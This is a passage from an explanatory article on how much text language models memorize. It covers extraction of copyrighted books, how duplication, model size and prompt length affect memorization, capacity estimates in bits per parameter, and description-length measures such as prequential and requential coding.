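Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. These results were exceptional, and most attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. But even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok produced amounts to about 3,700 words. None of the systems got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel of which Llama 3.1 70B covers 0.09%. They also failed on a novel from July 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data.

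The table's figures can't be used to rank the systems by how much they have memorized, because each comes from a single run and Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each system. GPT-4.1's figure mostly reflects its safeguards, since it refused to continue after the first chapter. Its weights may also contain later chapters.

A high score here is stronger evidence that the model has stored the book than high coverage in the survey is. The researchers compute coverage by giving the model 50 tokens of the real book before every suffix, so one mistake does not affect the next passage. A chatbot that continues its own output does not get this help, and once it departs from the text it may never return. For the same reason, a low score is weaker evidence than low coverage that the text is missing.

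### Copies, size, prompts and timing

Researchers had identified the main influences on memorization before anyone tested whole books. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the GPT-Neo family of open models on sequences from their training data. They found that the share of sequences a model completes exactly follows an approximate rule:

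share ≈ a + b × log x

Here x can be the number of copies of the sequence in the training data, the number of parameters in the model or the number of tokens in the prompt, and the constants a and b differ in each case. Multiplying x by ten therefore adds a fixed number of percentage points, about 19 for model size. The six-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. Those shares are high because the researchers deliberately included a lot of sequences with many copies.

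Memorization could correlate with the number of copies for other reasons, since people tend to copy text that is distinctive or formulaic. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of repetition directly in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. One common training set contained the same 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. The researchers removed repeated text and trained new models on the rest. These models produced memorized text about a tenth as often as models trained on the original data, and their accuracy was as good or better.

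The survey of books also shows signs that models memorize passages copied elsewhere. The seven largest models all memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines that Cooper and colleagues found all over the internet. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, yet Phi 4 completes a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Those passages are quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. A model can therefore reproduce parts of a book it was not trained on. Copies probably also explain much of the gap in memorization between famous and obscure books, but nobody outside Meta knows how often each book, or long excerpts from it, appeared in the Llama training data.

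For individual books, the effect of model size can be far from the average rule of 19 points per tenfold increase, because that rule averages over sequences that respond very differently. When Llama 3.1 goes from 8 to 70 billion parameters, the share of *Harry Potter* it has stored rises from 2.6% to 96.3%, while the share of *Sandman Slim* rises from 0.3% to 0.4%.

The effect of longer prompts also varies by book. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from 12.5% to nearly 80% when each suffix was preceded by 800 tokens of the real text instead of 50. The extra text was already in the weights, but 50 tokens were not enough to extract it. Coverage of the 2025 novel's own text stayed at zero however long the prompt was. Some passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power* also could not be extracted at any length tested, and the gains from longer prompts were levelling off.

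Size and prompt length can't explain why Llama 3.1 70B covers so much more of most famous books than Llama 1 65B. The amount of other training data might matter. Wei, Godbole and colleagues tested this in controlled experiments for *Hubble* (2025), training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and other texts a known number of times, and trained matching models without the insertions. Memorization depended on how frequent a text was relative to the whole training set, so the same number of copies led to less memorization in the larger set.

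On that basis alone, Llama 3 should have memorized less than Llama 1, since Meta trained it on roughly ten times as many tokens. But Meta also took books from LibGen, another pirate library, which would have duplicated many titles in Books3, and the extra copies may have outweighed the dilution. This is only a plausible explanation, and the *Hubble* models are much smaller than these Llama models.

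In six more models, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during different phases of training. The models could forget texts that appeared only early on. How much of a book remains in the finished weights therefore depends partly on when it last appeared in the training data.

### Why a low average can hide a whole book

Besides testing whole books, Cooper and colleagues estimated the average extraction rate for Books3. They drew 4,000 books at random, took ten passages from each, and repeated this twice with new samples. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate of the models tested, about 0.6% of passages. Companies facing lawsuits have cited low rates like this when describing memorization as a rare bug.

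The average extraction rate of 0.6% is compatible with very different distributions of stored text. If all of the nearly 200,000 books were 300 pages long, a model that had stored about 1,200 of them in full and nothing of the rest would have the same average rate as one that had stored about two pages of each.

The survey suggests that the first case is much closer to the truth. Llama 3.1 70B's average coverage of the random books is about 1.7%, and *The Alchemist* and *Slaughterhouse-Five* account for nearly half of that. Coverage of a typical random book is just over half a percent. We would expect this if memorization depends heavily on how often a text is copied, because only a few works circulate in many editions, excerpts and quotations.

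When storage is this concentrated, a random sample of passages reveals almost nothing about how much of a given book a model has stored. Suppose a model had stored one in every thousand books completely. A sample of ten passages from each of 4,000 books would include about four of those books. Their 40 passages, out of 40,000, would add only 0.1 percentage points to the average. Someone who saw only the average could not tell that the model had stored any book completely, let alone which one.

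The researchers chose *Harry Potter* because they expected popular books to be heavily memorized, so its high figure can't be generalized to books in general. It shows that a text with many copies can be heavily memorized, but the random half of the survey shows that this rarely happens. That half contains only about a hundred books, so one more bestseller among them would have changed the results noticeably.

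Coverage and extraction rates also measure different things, so they can differ for the same book and model. In the survey, exact matches from Llama 2 70B cover 71.8% of *The Great Gatsby*. In the beam-search study, only about 39% of the book's passages were extractable from the same model, even with near matches allowed. A character counts towards coverage if any of the many overlapping suffixes containing it is extractable, whereas every failed passage lowers the extraction rate.

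The result for one book does not reliably predict the results for similar books. Llama 3.1 70B covers 14.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 0.9% of his novel *The Water Dancer* and none of his memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*, although all three are in Books3.

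## How many bits a model can hold

Extraction tests examine one text at a time and don't count passages that the weights hold only in part. To measure how much training text a model holds in total, researchers need a quantity they can add up across texts, including partly stored ones. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses code length to define memorization in bits, then measures the most bits that models of different sizes can store.

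### Memorization as a saving in code length

The definition starts from entropy. H(X), the entropy of some data X, is the average number of bits that someone needs to describe it. H(X | Y) is the number they still need if they already have Y. The information that a trained model Θ̂ holds about its training data is the number of bits it saves:

mem = H(X) − H(X | Θ̂)

Part of this saving comes from grammar and other regularities that help with new text too. To separate that part, Morris and colleagues introduce Θ, which stands for the process that generates the data. It contains every regularity but no details of particular samples. Unintended memorization is what the trained model still saves for someone who already has Θ:

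mem_U = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

Generalization is the rest of the saving, mem − mem_U. The paper's example is a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. Someone who can do arithmetic can work out the answer, so a model that produces it may not have memorized it.

Entropies are averages over all the datasets that the process might have produced, whereas a researcher has one dataset and one model. Morris and colleagues therefore replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs a particular text x. For a reference model θ, which approximates the general distribution, and a trained model θ̂, the definition becomes

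mem_U(x) = K(x | θ) − K(x | θ, θ̂)

No algorithm can compute K in general, so they estimate it from the probabilities that the models give to the text. With only the reference model available, the text takes −log₂ p(x | θ) bits. With both models available, they use whichever gives the shorter code. The difference is

mem_U(x) ≈ max(0, log₂ p(x | θ̂) − log₂ p(x | θ))

This is how many bits shorter the trained model's code is than the reference model's, or zero if it is no shorter.

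Suppose a 50-token passage takes 830 bits to encode with a uniform code, 166 bits with the reference model and 7.6 bits with the trained model. The trained model saves about 822 bits compared with the uniform code. Of these, 158 are unintended memorization, and the other 664 are generalization because the reference model saves them too.

Matched controls serve a similar purpose, but they compare one model's predictions for many texts, while this method compares two models' predictions for the same text. It gives a number of bits for each text, and these numbers can be added. Morris and colleagues prove that, for independently drawn texts, the total cannot exceed the information the model holds about the whole dataset, which cannot exceed the information in its weights. A model with 16-bit parameters therefore cannot store more than 16 bits per parameter.

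### Filling a model with random data

With natural text, the result depends on the choice of reference model. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly from 2,048 symbols. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. There is no grammar to learn, and no sequence helps to predict another, so if a trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the difference must be information it has stored about that sequence.

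Researchers trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on datasets of increasing size. A model stored all of a small dataset, but once the dataset passed a certain size, the number of stored bits stopped rising. The researchers took this maximum as the model's capacity.

Models trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, had an average capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter across 16 combinations of depth and width. Individual models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. Training in float32, a 32-bit format, raised the average only to 3.83, so the models used hardly any of the extra 16 bits per parameter for storage. The often-quoted figure of about 3.6 comes from a line fitted to capacity against model size.

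One of the models had eight layers and 6.86 million parameters. In bfloat16, it stored 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 per parameter, which is the content of about 35,700 sequences. The parameters themselves take up about 110 million bits, so the stored data was less than a quarter of their size.

A full model spreads its capacity across its training sequences, rather than holding 35,700 of them completely and nothing of the others. Morris and colleagues trained a model with about a million parameters on 16,384 sequences, roughly three times as much data as it had room for. The number of bits saved on each sequence formed a single bell curve, with no separate groups of stored and unstored sequences. Based on its measured capacity, such a model holds about 230 bits of a typical sequence and is missing more than 470. An extraction test would recover almost nothing from it, even though it is full.

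The outcome changes when some sequences appear more often than others. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random binary sequences. The second most common sequence appeared half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The models memorized the sequences one after another, roughly from most to least common. Text on the web is also repeated very unevenly, which fits the concentration of memorized text in a few famous books.

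A model also needs a lot of training to reach its capacity. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so each sequence in a dataset of 35,700 would appear about 57,000 times. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the test with a model of 2.2 million parameters. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By then, growth had slowed to 2–4% per doubling of training.

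### From random tokens to real text

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They cut the pages into sequences of 64 tokens and removed all duplicates. One reference model was the same size as the model under test but was trained on the entire dataset. The other, which they call the oracle, was whichever model compressed the test text best, and it could be much larger.

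Unintended memorization, measured against the oracle, first rose with the amount of training data and then fell. A model trained on little text predicts that text better than the oracle does. As the dataset grows past the model's capacity, the model's advantage on individual texts shrinks, while its predictions for new text improve.

The loss on unseen text followed a pattern known as double descent. It rose as the size of the dataset approached the model's capacity, then dropped quickly once the dataset exceeded it. One theory is that a model with no room to store each text separately has to use the same parameters to represent what many texts have in common. The timing fits this theory, but the experiment doesn't show what changed inside the weights.

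Part of the fall in memorization comes from how the method measures it. Suppose a small model would need 200 bits to encode a text it had never seen, but needs 180 after training on it, so it has stored 20 bits about the text. If the larger oracle needs only 150 bits, the formula gives zero. The method therefore misses more of what small models store as their predictions get worse relative to the oracle's.

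The extraction results don't depend on a reference model. The researchers gave each model 32 tokens of a sequence and checked whether greedy decoding produced the rest. With the smallest datasets, it did so for every training sequence. With larger datasets, the success rate fell and then levelled off above zero at almost exactly the rate for sequences the model had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that generalization explains all successful extractions when the dataset is large enough and has no duplicates.

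That conclusion applies to an average over texts that each occur once, so it doesn't conflict with the recovery of *Harry Potter*, which circulates in many copies. Even without duplicates, the models stored some texts far better than others. In a 20-million-parameter model trained on about 65,000 mostly English sequences, the most memorized texts tended to have the rarest words. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence from a single token. Of the 20 most memorized sequences, 17 contained text in Japanese, Chinese or another language that was rare in the data. Such texts share few patterns with the rest of the data, so a model can shorten their codes mainly by storing details of the texts themselves.

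### Why other estimates are lower

Much of what people want from a language model is facts, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model can store by inventing people and giving each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. They drew these attributes at random from lists of known length, so they could calculate that each person's attributes contain 47.6 bits, plus a few for the name. They varied the sentences in the biographies and counted only the tokens that state a name or a fact.

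Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of nearly four million people. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Most of these bits stored facts the models could use, not memorized sentences. After Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models further on questions about half of the people, the models could answer questions about the other half. When each biography had only one fixed wording, the models stored almost as many bits but could hardly answer questions, even after further training. The same number of stored bits can therefore hold facts that a model can use or sentences that it can only recite.

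Three later studies measured capacity with other kinds of data. Nguyen and colleagues used their binary sequences. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", with one token for each part. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) gave each example a random label and scored only the label. They needed a capacity estimate for a study of grokking, in which a model begins to generalize long after fitting its training data.

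| Study | Training data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random 64-token sequences | Any saving in code length | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues | The same | Any saving in code length | 3.04 to 3.95, rising with training |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Savings on names and facts | About 2, or 1 for rarer facts |
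| Basareh and colleagues | Random three-part facts | Complete datasets recalled without error | 2.04 to 2.19 for larger datasets |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | Sequences recalled with 90% accuracy | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Savings on the label | 0.785 |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers count different things. Nguyen and colleagues ignore every sequence below 90% accuracy, so a model that held half of each sequence would score zero, while Morris and colleagues would count every bit it held.

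Repetition explains the difference between 1 and 2 bits in the biographies, but probably not the difference between 2 and 3.5. Basareh and colleagues showed their models each fact up to 40,000 times, searched extensively for good training settings and still found only slightly more than 2 bits. Facts may be harder to store than random sequences, or perfect recall may use up extra space. But their models had a single layer, so the comparison is not exact.

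Training settings probably account for much of Song and Ye's low figure. They tested capacity on tiny models with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Throughout training, they applied strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Both usually make memorization harder. Song and Ye describe their result as the storage these models achieved, not as an upper limit.

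Basareh and colleagues also found that the number of facts a model can store grows exponentially with its width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. This seems to contradict all the other results, because it would make the number of bits per parameter grow without limit. But their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds one such list for every token in the vocabulary. Each person or place had its own token, so the table grew with the dataset, and in the largest experiment it made up 99% of the model.

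That experiment used 49,920 facts, which carry about 700,000 bits. Only 4,617 parameters were outside the table. If they had stored everything, each would have held about 150 bits, far more than fits in a 32-bit number. Counting the table as well gives the usual figure of about 2 bits per parameter. The exponential growth therefore concerns how wide the network must be, and it doesn't show that large language models can store much more than earlier estimates suggested.

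Capacity depends much more on the number of parameters than on the amount of computation. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tested models that run the same layers several times before they predict a token, and reports that they stored the same number of bits whether they ran the layers one, four or eight times. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. With 32 experts per layer, a model used less than 9% of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model.

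*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the sizes of undisclosed models from the facts they can recall, summarizes earlier work as showing that models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. That range is reasonable for models trained to store as much as they can, but too high for what models store from ordinary training data, where many facts appear only a few times.

### What fits in a large model

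The capacity estimates make it possible to compare the room in a large model with the size of its training data. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the one that recited *Harry Potter*, and 15 trillion training tokens, the number that Morris and colleagues give for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold

70 billion × 3.6 = 252 billion bits

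or about 31.5 gigabytes. Spread evenly over the training data, that is

252 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.017 bits per token

A 50-token passage would get less than one bit, too little to double its probability. This is also why Morris and colleagues expect simple membership inference to fail for average texts in today's models.

Suppose that, beyond general knowledge of language, the model needs 3 bits to store each token of an ordinary text. This figure is illustrative, and the real number varies with the text and the model. Storing 15 trillion tokens word for word would then take 45 trillion bits, almost 180 times the model's estimated capacity.

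Even if the figure of 3.6 is too low, the model cannot hold a full copy of its training data, compressed or not. If it used all 16 bits of every parameter to store text, it would have only 0.075 bits per token, a fortieth of what it needs. Duplicates reduce the amount of distinct text, but the training data would fit only if everything in it appeared about forty times.

A single book is a different matter. A book of 100,000 tokens at 3 bits per token needs

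100,000 × 3 = 300,000 bits

or less than 40 kilobytes. That is about one part in 840,000 of the estimated capacity. Even if the book were so unusual that it needed 10 bits per token, it would take up only a 250,000th. The size of the model therefore gives no reason to think that any particular book is missing from it.

By the same calculation, a 70-billion-parameter model would have room for all of Books3. If its nearly 200,000 books were all of this length, they would need about 60 billion bits, less than a quarter of the model's capacity. Yet the survey of books showed that Llama 3.1 70B has not stored the whole collection in a readily extractable form. The calculation rules out a copy of the whole training corpus, but only tests on individual texts can show which parts the model has stored.

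In an ordinary model, any stored passages also have to share the 252 billion bits with grammar, facts and skills. Morris and colleagues measured capacity with random data, which contains none of these. Their estimates don't show how the weights are divided between stored passages and what the model has learned. Researchers measure learned structure by the lengths of codes for whole models, but that addresses a different part of the problem.

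Real training data also makes it hard to fill a model with details. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by mixing biographies that appeared 100 times each with many more that rarely repeated, which made up seven-eighths of the tokens. The models stored about 20 times fewer bits about the repeated people than they did without the extra text. When each repeated biography appeared 1,000 times, the models stored only 1.3 times fewer bits than they did with 100 appearances and no extra text. Marking the repeated biographies with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss at 100 appearances from 20-fold to 2-fold.

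Most web pages appear far fewer than 100 times in training, so a real model probably stores much less about them than its capacity would allow. But after long training on random sequences, the largest one-layer model that Nguyen and colleagues tested, with 57 million parameters, memorized some new 100-bit sequences after a single exposure.

### How far the estimates reach

These experiments used models much smaller than 70 billion parameters. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on random data in models with at most 20 million parameters, 3,500 times fewer. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with up to half a billion. Tan and colleagues used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but there they trained only small add-ons, called LoRA adapters, with at most about 1.2 million parameters. The adapters for the larger models stored about 2 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter. Capacity grew roughly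 in proportion to size across the ranges that Morris and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and Li tested, so a large departure from that trend at 70 billion parameters is unlikely, but nobody has measured capacity at that size.

Each figure is also a lower bound, because training improves the weights in small steps and may miss an arrangement that stores more. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that, in principle, the number of parameters needed to memorize N facts grows only about as fast as the square root of N. But N random facts carry at least about N bits, so each parameter would have to hold more bits as N grew, which a fixed number format allows only up to a point. A higher capacity would leave even more room for individual books, but the 16-bit limit would still prevent the model from storing the whole corpus.

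When researchers apply the definition to real text, their results depend heavily on the reference model. If the reference is too weak, the trained model's better grammar or arithmetic will count as memorization. If the reference has memorized a passage, the formula will undercount the trained model's memorization of it. Suppose two models can recite the opening of *Harry Potter*, and each encodes it in 8 bits. If one is used as the reference, the other's unintended memorization comes out as zero, even though both contain the text.

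This can easily happen, because the reference models for the text experiments had trained on all of the tested model's data and more. Removing duplicates reduced the problem there, but a reference model trained on the open web will have seen the most famous passages many times.

Even with a perfect reference model, this definition counts reciting widely copied text as generalization. The Sixth Amendment, for example, appears on so many web pages that a model of how web text is distributed ought to predict its wording. That may be reasonable for someone who wants to know how much of a model's capacity goes to the peculiarities of its training set, but it is the wrong answer for an author who wants to know whether the weights contain a widely copied book. The author needs a reference model trained on similar data without the book, like the matching models that *Hubble* trained without its inserted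 texts. Outsiders can rarely produce such a model for a commercial system, since they have neither its training data nor the means to repeat its training.

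## Measuring what a model has learned by its description length

Capacity experiments fill a model with random data, which has no regularities to learn. Measures of what a model has learned from real data rest on the idea that any regularity in the data allows a shorter description of it. The code lengths in earlier sections left out the length of the model because the receiver already had it. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best model is the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and the length of the data encoded with it.

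### A table and a rule

Song and Ye trained their small networks on division modulo a prime number, such as 113. Modulo 113, a/b is the number y between 0 and 112 for which b × y differs from a by a multiple of 113. For example, 3/2 = 58, because 2 × 58 = 116, which is 113 more than 3. Since b can't be zero, there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 problems.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit all the answers. One way is to list them in an agreed order. Each answer is one of the 115 tokens in the networks' vocabulary (the 113 numbers, a division sign and an equals sign), so the list takes

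12,656 × log₂ 115 ≈ 86,600 bits

Another way is to transmit a program that computes the answers. A line of Python that does this has about 60 characters, or just under 500 bits. The program's length would differ in another programming language, but that difference doesn't depend on the number of answers.

MDL compares such options with a two-part code:

total length = L(model) + L(data given the model)

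For the program, the first part is about 500 bits and the second is zero. A two-part code can also combine a rule with exceptions. If 100 of the 12,656 answers were wrong, the sender could send the program followed by a list of corrections. Each correction takes about 14 bits to identify the problem and 7 bits for the answer, so the program and corrections together take about 2,500 bits, far less than the table.

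The example suggests a general way to tell a table from a rule, since only the table's code grows with the data. For division modulo 199, the table has 39,402 answers and takes about 301,000 bits, while the program changes only in a few digits. A rule also covers cases that were not in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with addition modulo 5, where a table of three known sums does not include 2 + 4, but the rule gives the answer 1. Lists of exceptions and of facts that follow from no rule grow with the data, as tables do.

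To apply this test to a trained network, researchers need a short code for what the network has learned, but they have only a large collection of weights.

### Why counting parameters doesn't work

The simplest code for a network lists its weights. For division modulo 113, Song and Ye found that the smallest networks to master the task had somewhat fewer than 55,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, the parameters take up roughly 20 times as many bits as the full table of answers. Yet the networks trained on only half the problems and solved nearly all the others, so they must have learned something much more compact than a table.

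*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general argument. When a network with billions of parameters is trained from random starting values on a handful of examples, its final weights look complicated. But they must have a short description, because the random seed, the training program and the examples are enough to rebuild every weight exactly.

Ordinary compression software can't find such descriptions. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) ran gzip on the weights of a 38-million-parameter model, which shrank them only to 92.2% of their original size.

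The main subject of their paper is the use of language models as compressors. The principle goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948, and researchers had built compressors from neural networks since the 1990s. Delétang and colleagues tested it with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They used its probabilities to encode a gigabyte of Wikipedia, which shrank to 8.3% of its size. Gzip reached 32.3%, and the stronger program LZMA2 reached 23.0%. Although Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, it also compressed pieces of photographs to 48.0% and speech recordings to 21.0%, better than the standard formats for images and sound. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures, 43.4% and 16.4%.)

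The result on photographs is good evidence of general predictive skill, because Chinchilla is unlikely to have seen them. The Wikipedia result is harder to interpret, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia and some of the saving may come from stored text.

All these percentages leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and when Delétang and colleagues added this to the compressed version of one gigabyte of Wikipedia, the total was 14,008% of the original size. If the 8.3% rate held for any amount of similar text, the model and the compressed text together would take less space than the uncompressed text only after about 150 gigabytes of text, and less space than LZMA2's output only after about 950 gigabytes. For a model with 3.2 million parameters, trained on a tenth of the same Wikipedia file, the total was 17.7%.

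For any amount of data, there is therefore a best model size, beyond which extra parameters take up more space than they save. This holds only if the sender transmits every weight at two bytes. A better code for the weights would change the result completely.

### Sending the training instead of the weights

Prequential coding avoids sending the weights at all. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the untrained network's probabilities, which takes a lot of bits. The receiver decodes the batch, and both train their networks on it in exactly the same way. The sender encodes the second batch with the slightly better network, both train again, and so on. By the end, the receiver has all the data and an exact copy of the trained network. The total length is

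L = −log₂ P₀(batch 1) − log₂ P₁(batch 2) − … − log₂ Pₘ₋₁(batch m)

where Pₖ stands for the network's probabilities after k batches.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares this code with others on two standard sets of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. The receiver already had the images and needed only the labels. The figures are in thousands of bits and cover both the labels and the model.

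| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels sent without a model | 199 | 166 |
| 32 bits for every weight | more than 8,600 | more than 428,000 |
| Weights after pruning and rounding | more than 400 | more than 14,000 |
| Weights sent only as precisely as needed | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Storing the CIFAR-10 network's weights at full precision takes about 2,500 times as many bits as storing the training labels. But the prequential code encodes both the labels and a network with 93.3% accuracy on new images in about a quarter of the bits that the labels take alone.

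Blier and Ollivier also consider random labels. A network can learn these with perfect accuracy on its training images, but no code can shorten them on average. Each label the network stores shortens the data part of the description but lengthens the model part by at least as much, so storing random labels doesn't reduce the total description length.

### The area under the loss curve

A prequential code contains the training data as well as the model, and for text the data makes up most of it. To estimate the model's share, researchers subtract the number of bits that the same data would take with the finished model:

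information in the model ≈ L − (code length of the data under the final model)

Suppose a model trains on four blocks of a million tokens each, and as it improves, encoding them takes 10, 6, 4 and 3.5 bits per token, or 23.5 million bits in total. If the final model needs 3 bits per token for the same text, the data accounts for 12 million of those bits and the model for the other 11.5 million. On a graph of the training loss, the model's share is the area between the curve and its final level. This area is small when the data is so simple that the loss drops at once, or so random that the loss never drops.

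Researchers can estimate the information in a model by subtracting the finished network's loss from the prequential code length. The estimate includes stored examples if they measure that loss on the training data, but not if they measure it on new data. Suppose a network learns 1,000 random labels from ten categories. The prequential code takes at least about 3,300 bits on average, because each label is unpredictable when it first appears. The finished network gives its training labels a code length near zero, so subtracting that leaves all 3,300 bits as information in the model. On new random labels, the network does no better than chance, so subtracting its loss on those leaves nothing.

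In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why the area is not a rigorous measure of the model's description length. First, each of the two code lengths may be longer than the shortest possible one, so their difference could be too large or too small. Second, the theory behind the subtraction guarantees only that some program of about the right length can produce the model, not that the program would finish in a reasonable time.

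One theorem puts part of the estimate on firmer ground. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, study the version that subtracts the loss on the training data, which they call the regret. They write θ for the final weights, X for the training inputs and Y for the labels, and prove that on average

regret ≥ H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y)

The right-hand side is how many bits of information about the labels training has put into the weights. The regret, averaged over possible datasets, is therefore an upper bound on that information.

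The theorem applies only if the network gives the true training labels at least as high a probability as someone who knew the final weights and the training procedure could. This requirement limits the theorem's use for detecting memorization. Yang and colleagues say the condition fails when a network has learned too little or has memorized so strongly that its weights almost identify the labels. They can't check the condition directly in a real network. The code behind the theorem also depends on how the weights would vary across other possible labels, which nobody can calculate for a large network.

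Yang and colleagues tested the regret on 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. An existing estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap measured in loss, and 0.08 with the gap measured in classification errors. The results were similarly strong for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, except that three badly undertrained ones had a negative regret, which can't be a valid upper bound.

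Some of this agreement follows from how Yang and colleagues calculate the regret. The prequential code measures the loss on each batch before the network trains on it, so the regret is a sum of differences between performance on unseen data and on training data. The experiments show that the regret is a practical warning sign of poor generalization, but they are weaker evidence that it measures the contents of the weights. Yang and colleagues also tested only image classifiers and left transformers and language for later work.

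### A student that generates its own training data

Prequential codes are too long to reveal much about a language model. Even a perfect model can't predict every word, so the code keeps growing by several bits per token after the model has stopped learning. Qiu and colleagues avoid this with a method they call requential coding. The sender and receiver only need texts that would teach the model the same things, not a particular set of training texts.

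The method uses two models. The student is the model that the code describes. The teacher is usually a model of the same design that trains on real data, and only the sender has it. Each round goes as follows:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text. The receiver can generate the same series, because both sides have identical students and the same random seed.
2. The sender uses the teacher to choose one candidate, with a procedure that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's.
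3. The sender transmits the number of that candidate, and the receiver regenerates the text.
4. Both sides train their student on it.

The average number of bits per round is close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher Q and the student P, which measures how much their predictions differ:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ (Q(x) / P(x))

A biased coin shows why this takes fewer bits than sending real data. Suppose the teacher gives heads a probability of 90%, and the student gives it 80%. Encoding a particular series of flips with the student's probabilities takes about 0.52 bits per flip, but the divergence is only about 0.05 bits per flip. The other 0.47 bits would specify which flips came up heads, and the student doesn't need that to learn how biased the coin is. Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, a round takes only a few bits, however random the text is.

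Nobody transmits models this way in practice, because to choose a batch the sender would have to search through about 2^KL candidates, which is impossible when a batch's divergence is thousands of bits. Researchers can easily find the code length without this search by taking training batches directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

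### Shorter codes for larger models

Qiu and colleagues measured code lengths for models with up to a billion parameters. For models with 100 million parameters, the code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per training token than the prequential code. The prequential code was longer than a plain list of the weights at 32 bits each.

The requential code took about 1 bit per parameter for compute-optimal models, which train on 20 tokens per parameter to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. This is well below the roughly 3.6 bits per parameter that models can store from random data. Such a model can therefore be rebuilt from about a twentieth of a bit per training token. The number of bits per parameter fell further as the models grew.

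The total code length can also fall as models get larger. Qiu and colleagues took the final loss of their smallest model and measured how long a code each larger model needed to reach it. The code became shorter as the number of parameters rose about a hundredfold. It also became shorter when they averaged the predictions of more models, up to eight. Larger models learn more from each token, so they need less information from the teacher to reach a given loss. But the receiver also has to do more computation to rebuild a larger model, and Qiu and colleagues think some of the reduction in code length comes from this extra computation.

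A short code can also guarantee that a model will do well on new data. There are at most 2ᴸ models with codes of L bits, and if that number is small compared with the amount of training data, it is unlikely that any of them fits the data well by luck. In a simple form, for n independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

average loss on new data ≤ training loss + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

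With one bit of code for every 20 examples and a large n, the last term is about 0.13.

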